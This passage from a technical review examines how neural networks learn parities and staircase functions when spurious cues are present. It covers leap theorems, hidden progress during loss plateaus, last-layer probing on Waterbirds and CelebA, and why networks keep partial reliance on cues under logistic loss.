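When a network starts training on the four-term staircase in the table's second row with squared error, its output is still close to zero. The gradient on a neuron's weight i is then, up to a constant, the average of y · xᵢ · a, where a is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, as in the one-neuron calculation of Barak and colleagues.

For the first bit, y · x₁ = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄. The constant 1 gives x₁ a strong signal from the first step.

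For the second bit, y · x₂ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₃x₄. A neuron with no weight on x₁ is active equally often for both values of x₁, so the x₁ term averages to zero. Once the weight on x₁ has grown, the neuron is active mostly when x₁ is +1, and the average rises towards ½. The weight on x₂ then gets a signal that the weights on noise bits don't. Similarly, y · x₃ contains the term x₁x₂, which gives a signal once some neurons respond to x₁ and x₂ together.

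The parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ has no such starting point, because x₁ gets a signal only if the neuron's activity already correlates with x₂x₃x₄. In a string of d bits, that signal is of order d^(−3/2), so detecting it takes about d³ examples. For a parity of k bits, it takes about d^(k−1) examples.

### What the theorems cover

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, asked which functions of a few bits a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. They proved that a leap of 1 is necessary, because with any larger leap the error stays above a fixed level. A leap of 1 is also sufficient, except for a vanishing fraction of coefficient choices, including some symmetric ones. The proof covers very wide networks in which each neuron contributes a tiny share of the output. Its approximation breaks down when training runs for many more than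 d steps, so it can't give the training time for larger leaps.

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, the same researchers conjecture that training with one fresh example per step takes about

d^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total computation is d times larger, because every step updates d weights in each neuron.

They prove a version of this for normally distributed inputs instead of ±1 inputs, and for sums of nested products in which each product makes a leap of at least 2. They also change the training procedure, training the first layer alone, with a limit on the size of its weights, and then the last layer. With a fixed learning rate, the proof gives the right total time but not the length of each plateau. For ±1 inputs and ordinary training, the formula for larger leaps remains a conjecture, supported by simulations and a matching lower bound for correlational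 queries.

One simulation trained both layers of a 300-neuron network together on strings of d = 100 bits. The target was the sum of four terms, the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits (their leaps). The error fell in separate drops with plateaus between them. The network learned the first term in roughly d steps, the next two on a scale of d³ (a million) steps, and the last on a scale of d⁴ (100 million) steps.

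On its own, that last product has a leap of 14, for which the formula gives 10²⁶ steps. The formula leaves out constants that depend on the degree and matter a lot here. But even the exact calculation for a neuron with equal weights gives about 10¹⁸ examples before the signal on a relevant weight matches the noise.

Adding a single term to the target can save most of the training time. Learning a parity of 2k bits in a d-bit string takes about d^(2k−1) steps. If the target also contains the parity of k of those bits, the leap falls from 2k to k and the time to about d^(k−1). For a ten-bit parity in a 100-bit string, the estimate falls from 10¹⁸ steps to 10⁸.

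A small leap also helps regression trees that choose one input at a time. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) finds that these trees need few examples when the leap is 1 but a number exponential in d when it is larger, so a large leap harms them much more than it harms neural networks.

### Shared bits and separate bits

The early terms of a staircase differ from a spurious cue in two ways. The first is their effect on the remaining error. After a network trained with squared error has learned x₁, the remaining error is x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. Each of these terms is as strong as before, because different parities are uncorrelated when all strings are equally likely. But in the data of Qiu and colleagues, the cue and the core feature are correlated by design, so learning the cue weakens the core feature's gradient.

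The other difference is that learning x₁x₂ gives the network two of the bits it needs for x₁x₂x₃x₄, whereas learning x₅x₆ gives it none.

To compare the two effects, take a 21-bit string with the core feature x₁x₂x₃x₄ and λ = 0.9. The cue is either x₁x₂ or x₅x₆. Both cues have degree two and a correlation of 0.8 with the label. Learning either one leaves 36% of the gradient that balanced data would give, because the factor 4λ(1 − λ) depends only on how often the cue and the core feature agree.

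With the cue x₁x₂, however, some neurons now have large weights on x₁ and x₂. Suppose one of them has weights of 1 on all the other bits. It is always active when x₁ and x₂ are both +1 and never active when both are −1. When they differ, it is active if most of the other 19 bits are +1. On balanced data, the signal on the weight of x₃ is 0.046, ten times as large as in a neuron whose weights are all 1.

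| Situation | Signal on balanced data | Fraction of gradient left | Examples until noise equals signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No useful cue | 0.0046 | 1 | 23,000 |
| Network has learned x₅x₆ | 0.0046 | 0.36 | 65,000 |
| Network has learned x₁x₂ | 0.046 | 0.36 | 650 |

The cue on the core's own bits makes the next core bit about 36 times as easy to detect, while the cue on outside bits makes it almost three times as hard. The gap widens in longer strings because the cue on the core's own bits leaves only two bits to find instead of four, so the time scales as d instead of d³.

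A cue that uses the core's own bits can still slow learning of the core if it is reliable enough. In this example, the weaker gradient cancels the benefit when 4λ(1 − λ) falls to 0.01, which happens at λ ≈ 0.9975.

This calculation goes beyond the leap theorems, which assume independent inputs, because both cues make the inputs dependent. If x₁x₂ agrees with x₁x₂x₃x₄ on 90% of examples, then x₃ and x₄ are equal on 90% of them. With the outside cue, the product of all six bits is +1 on 90% of examples. The calculation also assumes that neurons that have learned the cue can go on to learn more bits. In Qiu and colleagues' runs, almost all such neurons stayed on the cue's bits, and LaBonte and Muthukumar likewise found separate groups of neurons for the two features. But in both tasks the cue and the core feature shared no bits, so neurons that had learned the cue had not already learned part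 of the core feature.

A cue on other bits can delay learning of a core feature even when that feature has a small leap. The staircases in Qiu and colleagues' experiments have a leap of 1, and the cue still delayed learning them.

### Learning the parts alongside the whole

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows how much shared bits can help. The hard task was to compute the parity of 16 out of 64 bits. Four easy tasks each used a different four of those 16 bits, and additional control bits in the input indicated which task to solve. When a network with two hidden layers trained on all five tasks in equal proportion, it learned the 16-bit parity in 27 of 40 runs, usually within 200 million examples, only a fifth of which came from the hard task. When it trained on the hard task alone, it failed in all 40 runs, even after two billion examples.

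Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second multiplies them, which is only a four-bit problem. Networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly and succeeded in 19 of 40 runs. They still did better than networks trained on the hard task alone, so reusing finished parities in a later layer can't be the whole explanation, and finding the relevant bits may help by itself.

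The easy tasks here were not spurious cues, because the control bits kept the tasks separate and a network could solve an easy task without reducing its error on the hard one. Michaud and colleagues also call the task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show equally strong effects.

Training on related targets together doesn't always help. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a chain of parities in which each three-bit target includes the previous result. Revealing that result reduces the problem to a two-bit parity, which a model can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length. But the paper notes that, depending on the architecture, learning the whole chain jointly could be easier because the targets share information, or harder because they interfere. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio,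 Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) derives a formula for this trade-off in linear networks, where the benefit of a second task depends on how strongly the tasks correlate and how noisy their labels are. The formula predicts the final error, not how long a hard feature takes to learn.

### Unbalanced inputs and curricula

A parity is hard for gradient descent only because no single bit correlates with the label. Daniely and Malach removed this obstacle by changing the inputs in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020). In half of their examples all bits are random, and in the other half the relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1. If the number of relevant bits is odd, the label in the second half equals every relevant bit, so each relevant bit agrees with the label on 75% of all examples.

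So each relevant bit is an easy cue with λ = 0.75 and is also part of the core feature. Daniely and Malach prove that the first gradient step picks out the relevant bits in enough neurons for later training to fit the parity. The proof only covers parities in which the number of relevant bits is at most about the tenth root of the input length, and building such a dataset requires knowing the relevant bits in advance.

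Making every bit lean the same way works without that knowledge. Suppose each bit has an average of 0.5 instead of 0, and write it as 0.5 + zᵢ, where zᵢ averages zero. The three-bit parity becomes

x₁x₂x₃ = 0.125 + 0.25(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + 0.5(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃.

In terms of the zᵢ, this function has a leap of 1. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) explains that the bias converts a single product into a staircase.

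The bias can differ from bit to bit. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) proves that a random bias gives most functions of a few bits a leap of 1. A two-layer network can then learn any such function from about d² examples, whatever its degree. The hardness of parities therefore depends on the bits being exactly balanced. Each bit in Qiu and colleagues' data is exactly balanced on its own, so the core parity is about as hard as it can be. With less balanced inputs, the core feature might take much less time to learn, and the delay could be shorter too.

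According to *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), a network trained only on strongly biased strings can reach zero training loss and still make many mistakes on balanced strings, because it has hardly seen any. A curriculum that starts with biased strings and then moves on to balanced ones fixes this problem.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, tested whether the order of training examples alone affects learning. Their data mix ordinary strings with a small share of sparse ones, in which nearly all bits are +1. For parities of six or more bits and a sparse share below about 1/d³, they prove that a two-layer network can learn the parity in about d steps if it trains on the sparse strings first. A fully connected network of similar size that trains on the same mixture in random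 order is still near chance after that many steps. The negative result applies to gradient descent with added noise, and the positive one requires training one layer at a time with an unusual loss.

In experiments with ordinary training, the target was a five-bit parity in 100-bit strings, and the sparse strings contained one −1 on average. Training without the curriculum took longer when sparse strings were rarer in the full data, while the number of steps with the curriculum didn't depend on how rare they were. But when half of the strings were sparse, the curriculum slowed learning.

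Abbe and colleagues also tried three targets with two terms each, and the results fit the idea that new bits are what count:

| Target | New bits in the longer term | Effect of the curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁⋯x₅ + ½x₁⋯x₆ | 1 | Helped with the whole function |
| x₁⋯x₅ + ½x₆⋯x₁₁ | 6 | Helped only with the first term |
| ½(x₁x₂ + x₁⋯x₆) | 4 | Hardly helped |

The second target resembles the case of a cue on outside bits, since finding x₁ to x₅ gives no information about x₆ to x₁₁. In the third, the two terms share bits, but the network still has to find four of the hard term's bits after it learns the easy one.

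### Half-trained teachers

In distillation, a small network, the student, trains on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, studied a six-bit parity in 100-bit strings, with a teacher of 50,000 hidden neurons and a student of 100. The teacher plateaued for about 9.7 million steps, then learned the parity over roughly the next million. During that transition, the teacher's outputs correlated much more strongly with each of the six relevant bits than with the other 94. These correlations faded as it finished learning.

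Panigrahi and colleagues saved the teacher at the beginning, middle and end of the transition. For each saved version, they trained a student on that version for a million steps and then on the finished teacher. Only the student that started with the mid-transition teacher reached 100% accuracy. The researchers made the teacher's outputs nearly as definite as ordinary labels, so the benefit didn't come from information about the teacher's uncertainty.

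They also prove that, for a parity of k bits and a fixed target accuracy, the number of examples a student needs grows as d² with such a teacher, compared with at least d^(k−1) from the labels alone. For six bits, the latter is at least d⁵. The proof assumes large batches and a simplified two-stage training procedure, while the experiments trained on one example at a time.

No single bit predicts a parity, so the teacher is wrong to depend on single bits. This error still helps the student, so an easy feature can speed up learning even if it doesn't remain part of the target. The feature has to involve the right bits, and here the student also stopped training on it after it had helped. A spurious cue in an ordinary dataset stays in the data throughout training, so even a cue that uses the core feature's own bits keeps weakening the gradient while the network learns the rest.

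## Is the core feature being learned while the loss is flat?

In the 20-bit task at λ = 0.9, a network that uses only the cue, and uses it as well as possible, has an accuracy of 90% and a loss of 0.325 nats (the unit for losses based on natural logarithms). If it then finds nine of the ten core bits, neither its accuracy nor its loss can improve, because the nine bits carry no information about the label without the tenth. The loss can therefore stay flat whether the network has made no progress on the core feature or a lot.

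Accuracy can stay flat after the loss has started to fall. In the simplified network from the gradient calculation, the core part adds the same margin to every example and the cue part always adjusts to the best output. Accuracy stays at 90% until the core margin reaches about 1.4, when the network starts classifying minority examples correctly. By then the loss has already fallen from 0.325 to 0.12. In a real network the core margin varies between examples, so accuracy would rise more gradually.

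### Weights that grow before the loss falls

Barak and colleagues looked for signs of progress inside networks that were learning parities with no spurious cue in the data. They define a progress measure as any quantity computed from the current state of training that helps predict how much longer the run will take. One of their measures is the largest change in any first-layer weight since the start of training. It grew noticeably faster than it would have by chance, even while the loss and accuracy seemed stuck.

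Each batch pushes every weight in a partly random direction, so the irrelevant weights follow a random walk. The relevant weights do too, but with a slight drift. After t steps, the drift has moved a weight by an amount proportional to t, and the noise by an amount proportional to √t. If the drift per step is a hundredth of the noise, the two displacements are equal after 10,000 steps. In the runs that Barak and colleagues plotted, the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

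The lack of early successes in a million runs counts against the idea that the network finds the right bits by random search. Random search would also get faster in proportion to the number of neurons, since each neuron could search independently. Barak and colleagues tested this with up to three million neurons on three-bit parities in strings of 30, 40 and 50 bits. Extra neurons made very slow runs rarer but did not produce the proportional speed-up.

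A progress measure rules out a search that keeps no memory of earlier attempts, but it doesn't prove that learning is gradual. For example, a program that tries every set of bits in a fixed order has a progress measure, which is its position in the list.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied plateaus in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the transformers often learned a partial solution, and their attention patterns, which determine what parts of the input they combine, improved before the loss fell. Altering the attention patterns changed how long the plateau lasted. A network that follows only a spurious cue also has a partial solution, but Gopalani and Hu did not study such cues.

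### How much of training looks flat

Barak and colleagues also proved that the plateau takes up nearly all the training time of the idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, if k is at least 3. Each sum covers its own block of m bits, exactly one of which is relevant. The error is below 49% for only a fraction of the training time, of order m^(1−k/2), which shrinks as the blocks get longer.

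The calculation is short if all weights start at 1 and the loss is minus the label times the output. The average gradient on an irrelevant weight is zero, so these weights stay at 1. The gradient on a relevant weight is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, so a relevant weight v grows at rate v^(k−1). For k = 4, this gives

v = 1/√(1 − 2t),

which becomes infinite at t = 0.5.

In a 100-bit string, each of the four blocks has 24 irrelevant bits. Their sum is typically about 5 in size, so a relevant weight of 1 rarely changes the sign of the block's total. Accuracy stays at 50.03% until the relevant weights, v, reach 2 at t = 0.375, three quarters of the way through training. By then the four relevant weights have doubled, while the other 96 haven't changed. For a ten-bit parity in a string of the same length, the error is at least 49% for 99.98% of training.

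These figures exaggerate how sudden the end is. With this loss, the gradient keeps growing after the network gets an example right, whereas with logistic loss it shrinks. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and no spurious cue.

### Progress with a cue present

A cue should slow this hidden progress without stopping it. Once a network has learned a cue with λ = 0.9, the drift of the core weights falls to 36% of its former size and the noise to 60%. In the example above, the drift would catch up with the noise after about 28,000 steps instead of 10,000.

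The individual neurons that Qiu and colleagues plotted are consistent with this. The neurons that ended up computing the core feature were those that had not picked up the cue at the start, and they gradually shifted their weight towards the core bits. The plots show the direction of change, but they don't measure how far the network as a whole had got at each point of the plateau.

Decoded core correlation comes closer to measuring how much of the core feature the hidden layers represent. Qiu and colleagues computed it after every epoch and found that refitting the last layer consistently improved core correlation, especially early in training. So for part of that time, the hidden layers represented more of the core feature than the predictions reflected.

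In the parity task, if a linear fit can recover the core parity from the hidden layer, the layer must have learned it. The random starting weights can't explain a high decoded core correlation. Each neuron's output is a fixed function of the input until training changes it. A linear fit to 100 fixed functions can explain some fraction of each parity's variance, and these fractions add up to at most 100 over all possible parities. There are 184,756 ten-bit parities on 20 bits, so the fit explains at most about 0.05% of the variance of an average one.

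The reverse doesn't hold, because the weights can make progress while the decoded core correlation is zero. In their proofs, Qiu and colleagues build a parity of k bits from k + 1 neurons (11 for a ten-bit parity) that weight those bits equally, give all other bits zero weight and have different thresholds. The weights on the core bits can grow for a long time before the hidden layer contains anything like this set of neurons, and the loss and decoded core correlation may not change during that time.

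### Birds that the network recognises but outvotes

Image networks often represent the core feature while their predictions follow the cue. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird type, then tested the networks on ordinary scenes and on the same birds against plain grey.

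| Agreement rate in training | Worst group, ordinary scenes | Worst group, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network's training data had no birds on the wrong background, but the network still recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the first one did.

In a network trained on Waterbirds, the output for a whole picture was roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird was therefore already affecting the output, but the background could outweigh it when the two disagreed. This result also supports the assumption behind the factor 4λ(1 − λ), that the network's output splits into a cue part and a core part.

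However, these networks had first trained on ImageNet, and most of their knowledge of birds came from there, so high decoded accuracy on Waterbirds is mostly evidence about pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, refitting the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. But a network whose hidden layers had trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% when Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to it. When they started from random weights instead, the network scored 6.9% on the worst group, and refitting raised this only to 53.9%, little better than guessing.

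CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, gives better evidence that training on the task can build the representation. The task is to tell whether a person is blond, and the cue is gender. A network trained from random weights scored 39.8% on the worst group, and refitting its last layer raised this to 85.0%. ImageNet features without training on CelebA reached only 73.1%. But the cue is weak in the sense used here, because blond women and non-blond men make up only 55% of the images. λ is therefore about 0.55, and a network that used only gender would have a loss close to that of guessing.

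### Stronger cues and random starting weights

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small network from random weights on coloured handwritten digits. Each of the five classes had a usual colour, and the researchers varied how often digits had their class's colour.

| Share of digits in the usual colour | Worst group, as trained | Worst group, last layer refitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
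| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

When colour and digit were uncorrelated, the network scored 94.5%. When the correlation was 99.5%, it misclassified every image in its worst group, but refitting the last layer raised accuracy on that group to 80.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. A more reliable colour cue made the digits harder to decode, but it lowered the network's own accuracy far more.

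A hidden layer trained for one purpose can be useful for another, so a decoded accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that the network learned 80% of the task. To measure this effect, Kirichenko and colleagues used stacked pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the cue. The core feature below was a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. As a control, they trained a network on the top digits alone and then refitted only its last layer to predict the lower picture. It reached an accuracy of 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks.

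At λ = 0.95 and 0.99, networks trained on the stacked pictures beat this control in all three tasks, and their decoded accuracy nearly matched that of networks trained without the top digit, so they had learned the core feature. At λ = 1, they clearly beat the control only in the task with a 7 or 9, by 99% to 92%. For clothes and vehicles, their decoded accuracy was about the same as the control's, which gives no evidence that they had learned anything about these features from the labels.

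### When the hidden layers lack the core feature too

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core feature is decodable with high accuracy if λ is below 1, or if the gap in complexity is smaller than the gap between handwritten digits and vehicles. Qiu and colleagues' harder tasks don't fit this rule well. In their difficult staircase task, λ was 0.9, but refitting the last layer undid less than a third of the damage. The rule probably works best when the core feature is easy enough for the network to learn almost perfectly from the available data.

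Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found cases where an easier feature made a harder one less decodable, even when the harder one was more predictive. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that in many practical tasks, networks represent the core feature well while relying on the cue.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, the core weights barely grow while the cue is taking over. Much of the difference between this result and findings of hidden progress comes from the agreement rate, which approaches 1 in their theorem. In their single-neuron model, once the cue has settled, the core weight doubles every 1.8 units of time at λ = 0.9, every 7.6 at 0.99 and every 50 at 0.999. The core weight grows in all three cases, but with a very reliable cue it may grow too slowly to matter before training ends.

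### What probes can miss

A probe is a classifier fitted to a network's hidden layers, and its accuracy depends partly on how researchers fit it. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer with 2,048 inputs to about 500 balanced images. Their worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and 87.7% without it. The penalty helped about as much as training the hidden layers on Waterbirds did.

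The choice of examples for refitting also matters. On CelebA, refitting on balanced images from the training set gave 80.7%, while refitting on images the network hadn't seen gave 88.3%. The network has already adjusted its hidden layers to the minority images in the training set, so it may represent them differently from new ones.

A refitted last layer can also keep using the cue. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied the method, including on medical data, and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Good decoded accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe relies on the core feature alone.

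Removing the cue from the input avoids fitting a probe, but it may not stop the network from using the cue. If researchers black out the top digit in a stacked picture, the network may treat the empty space as a 1, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0.

Finally, a probe applied only at the end of training can't show when the network learned the feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports that the length of training had little effect on decoded accuracy, as one would expect if much of the representation was there from the start. To find out whether a network learns the core feature during a plateau, researchers have to start from weights that don't already represent it and apply the probe repeatedly during training. Qiu and colleagues did this in the Boolean tasks, so those tasks give the most direct evidence that the hidden layers can represent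 the core feature before the predictions reflect it.

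## Does the network drop the cue after it learns the core feature?

Hidden layers can represent the core feature while the predictions still follow the cue, and a network that labels every string correctly can still represent the cue. Whether a network has dropped the cue therefore depends on what one measures. The cue may still be decodable, meaning that a refitted last layer can recover it from the hidden layers. It may still influence the output, making the network more confident when the cue and core feature agree than when they don't. Or it may still decide predictions, in which case the network gets minority examples wrong.

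In the Boolean tasks, the cue eventually stops determining the network's predictions. Qiu and colleagues report that the network ends up fitting the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. But a reliable cue usually stays decodable and keeps influencing the output.

### What remains inside the network

In the parity task, Qiu and colleagues tracked the decoded correlation of the four-bit cue for several values of λ. When λ was high, this correlation stayed high long after the network had learned the core feature. The total weight of the neurons that compute the cue also stayed high, in both the hidden layer and the last layer. Adding a penalty on large weights to the loss didn't change this. At λ of about 0.6, both quantities fell as the network learned the core feature. In either case, the network stopped learning the cue at about the time its correlation with the core feature overtook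 its correlation with the cue.

A high decoded correlation can't come from the random starting weights alone. By the same argument as for the core parity, a linear fit to 100 untrained neurons explains at most about 2% of the variance of an average four-bit parity on 20 bits. For photographs, a decodable cue is weaker evidence, because the network may have already learned to represent backgrounds during pretraining on other images.

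The last-layer weights show that the trained network was still using its cue neurons. In the parity task, the weights averaged 0.97 for cue neurons and 1.53 for core neurons. In the staircase task, they averaged 0.77 and 1.38. Because both groups still had substantial weights, refitting the last layer on balanced data can still change the predictions.

### Separate neurons for the two features

In the Boolean tasks, neurons that pick up the cue mostly keep it, while others learn the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found a similar division in a four-layer network trained on staircases of degree 10 and 14 at λ = 0.9. Core neurons in one layer took their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below, and cue neurons took theirs mainly from cue neurons.

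LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations showed the same pattern for a one-bit cue. Neurons with large weights on the two core bits had small weights on the cue, and vice versa. There were more core neurons when the cue was less reliable. Where the network learned XOR, the cue weights shrank but did not vanish.

In image networks, a neuron's weights alone don't show which feature it is used for. Qiu and colleagues instead refitted the last layer, which has 2,048 inputs, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue. They then counted the neurons whose weights exceeded a small threshold in each fit. The final column below gives the overlap expected between two random groups of neurons of the same sizes.

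| Dataset | Core neurons | Cue neurons | Shared | Shared by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| Stacked pictures | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 10 |

They interpret the small overlap as evidence that the network forms two separate groups of neurons. But chance would produce about the same overlap, so the counts show that a few neurons are enough to decode each feature, not that training keeps the groups apart.

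In a second, more informative test, the researchers removed the shared neurons. On Waterbirds, the decoded correlation fell only from 0.834 to 0.779 for the bird and from 0.826 to 0.816 for the background. With the stacked pictures, removing them made almost no difference. The network therefore doesn't need the same neurons for both features.

Even if the last-layer neurons split into two groups, the whole network may not. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) retrained parts of vision models and found that no single layer was responsible for the harm cues cause. Earlier layers mostly helped encode the cue, later layers mostly degraded the core feature, and the interaction between layers mattered. Li and colleagues' model allows for such interactions through a separate category for connections between core and cue neurons, but it assumes the two groups from the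 outset.

### Why cue neurons don't switch to the core feature

Qiu and colleagues prove that for parities, a cue neuron may receive no gradient on the core bits, and so not start learning the core feature, even after the network relies on that feature for its predictions.

Suppose that the cue bits alone determine whether the neuron is active, and that the network's output depends only on the values of the two parities. Then all examples with the same cue bits and the same group, majority or minority, have the same label and the same error. As with any parity, each core bit is +1 in half of these examples and −1 in the other half, so the average of y · xᵢ over them is zero. This holds for every setting of the cue bits, so the neuron's weight on a core bit gets no gradient signal.

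The lemma's condition is that the absolute values of the neuron's core weights add up to less than any one of its cue weights. That isn't always enough. If a neuron has four equal cue weights, and two of the cue bits are +1 and two are −1, their contributions cancel and the core bits determine whether the neuron is active. The argument works if the neuron also adds a constant to its weighted sum, for example one equal to a single cue weight, so that the cue's contribution plus the constant is never close to zero.

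The argument fails for staircases. Even among examples with the same cue bits and the same label, the first core bit agrees with the label more often than not, so a cue neuron does get a signal to start learning the core feature. Yet almost all cue neurons kept encoding the cue in the staircase runs. A missing gradient cannot explain this. Perhaps other neurons learn the core feature first and leave little error to correct.

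If the neurons that learned the cue can't switch to the core feature, they take up part of the network permanently. Qiu and colleagues point out that a small network might then have too few neurons left to learn the core feature.

### The best cue output once the core feature is learned

The lemma explains why cue neurons don't acquire the core feature, but not why they keep the cue. They keep it because, with logistic loss, some reliance on the cue always lowers the loss.

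As before, let γc be the core margin and γs the cue output, which raises the margin on majority examples and lowers it on minority examples. The average loss is

λ · log(1 + e^(−γc−γs)) + (1 − λ) · log(1 + e^(−γc+γs)).

For a fixed core margin γc, the loss is lowest where its slope with respect to γs is zero, which means

λ / (1 + e^(γc+γs)) = (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(γc−γs)).

The left side is the majority's share of the total error and the right side is the minority's. As calculated earlier, the best cue output falls from log(λ/(1 − λ)) to half that value as the core margin grows. In between, the condition is a quadratic equation in e^(γs), with the solution

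e^(γs) = [2λ − 1 + √((2λ − 1)² + 4λ(1 − λ)e^(2γc))] / [2(1 − λ)e^(γc)].

At λ = 0.9, this gives:

| Core margin γc | Best cue output γs | Margin on majority | Margin on minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.57 | −0.57 |
| 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.83 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 4.16 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 6.11 | 3.89 |
| Very large | 1.10 | γc + 1.10 | γc − 1.10 |

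Past a core margin of 1.42, the cue no longer decides predictions, but it goes on influencing the output at every later stage.

The ratio γs/γc tends to zero, but the best cue output γs does not, although Qiu and colleagues say it does. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, because they also argue that real training stops at a finite core margin, where the best cue output is positive.

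Dropping the cue entirely never minimizes the loss. When the network ignores the cue (γs = 0), the slope of the loss with respect to γs is −(2λ − 1)(1 − φ(γc)), where φ(γc) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This slope is negative for any λ above 0.5 and any finite core margin, so a little reliance on the cue lowers the loss. It makes the network more confident on the majority and less confident on the minority, and the first effect is stronger because the majority is larger.

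However, once the network has learned the core feature well, the cue can reduce the loss only slightly. At λ = 0.9 and a core margin of 5, the best cue output lowers the loss by 40%, but only from 0.0067 to 0.0040. The gradient on the cue neurons is correspondingly weak, so training puts little pressure on the network to either strengthen or discard the cue.

The same calculation explains why the cue weights rise and then fall in the XOR task. In the single-neuron model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the cue weight is the square root of the cue's output. At λ = 0.9, it should therefore fall by 29%, from 1.48 to √1.10 ≈ 1.05, as the core feature grows, and then stay there. These figures may not hold for the simulated networks, where several neurons contribute, but they show how a cue can shrink visibly without disappearing.

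The calculation explains less well why a cue with λ near 0.6 stops being decodable. It implies the best cue output there is small but still positive, falling from 0.41 to 0.20. Refitting the last layer can amplify a small output, so a weak cue should remain decodable if the neurons that compute it are intact. The fall in decoded correlation means those neurons changed, which the two-margin model can't represent.

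### Dilution in linear models

For their simplest task, in which a linear classifier receives the core feature and the cue as two ±1 inputs, Nagarajan and colleagues give exact formulas. With exponential loss, e^(−margin), and zero initial weights, the weights after training time t are

core weight = ½ · [log(1 + 2λt) + log(1 + 2(1 − λ)t)]

cue weight = ½ · [log(1 + 2λt) − log(1 + 2(1 − λ)t)].

At λ = 0.9, they develop as follows:

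| Training time t | Core weight | Cue weight | Cue relative to core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

With exponential loss, the cue weight never falls, and it approaches the limit given by the two-margin calculation from below. This is because e^(−γc) is a common factor of the whole loss, so the best cue output is the same at every core margin. With logistic loss, if the network learns the cue first, the cue weight rises to twice this limit and then comes back down.

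In the linear model, the classifier never unlearns the cue, but its weight becomes smaller relative to the core feature's weight. The ratio of cue weight to core weight shrinks only as 1/log t because each further unit of core weight takes about e times as long to learn as the one before.

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for this effect in neural networks. They built a balanced dataset from two copies of a set of images, one in which the cue matched the label and one in which it was reversed. For a second dataset, they repeated the matching copy until it outnumbered the reversed copy ten to one, a λ of about 0.91. Both datasets contain the same distinct images, so the reversed images are no easier to memorise in one than in the other. Any difference between the trained networks must therefore come from how often the cue matched the label.

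The researchers ran this comparison with a fully connected network on handwritten digits, where the cue was an extra channel of pixels that were all on or all off, and with a ResNet on small photographs, where the cue was a coloured line. In both cases, the network trained on the lopsided data performed worse when they made the cue stronger at test time or changed its correlation with the label.

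Making the cue stronger can show that a network still responds to it, even if the cue no longer decides any predictions on ordinary data. If a network has a core margin of 5 and a cue output of 1.11, it classifies all minority examples correctly in training. But if the cue output grows in proportion to the strength of the cue, the network follows the cue again once the cue is more than 4.5 times as strong after deployment. Blurring or partly hiding the core feature would have a similar effect, because it lowers γc instead of raising γs.

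### Does weight decay remove the cue?

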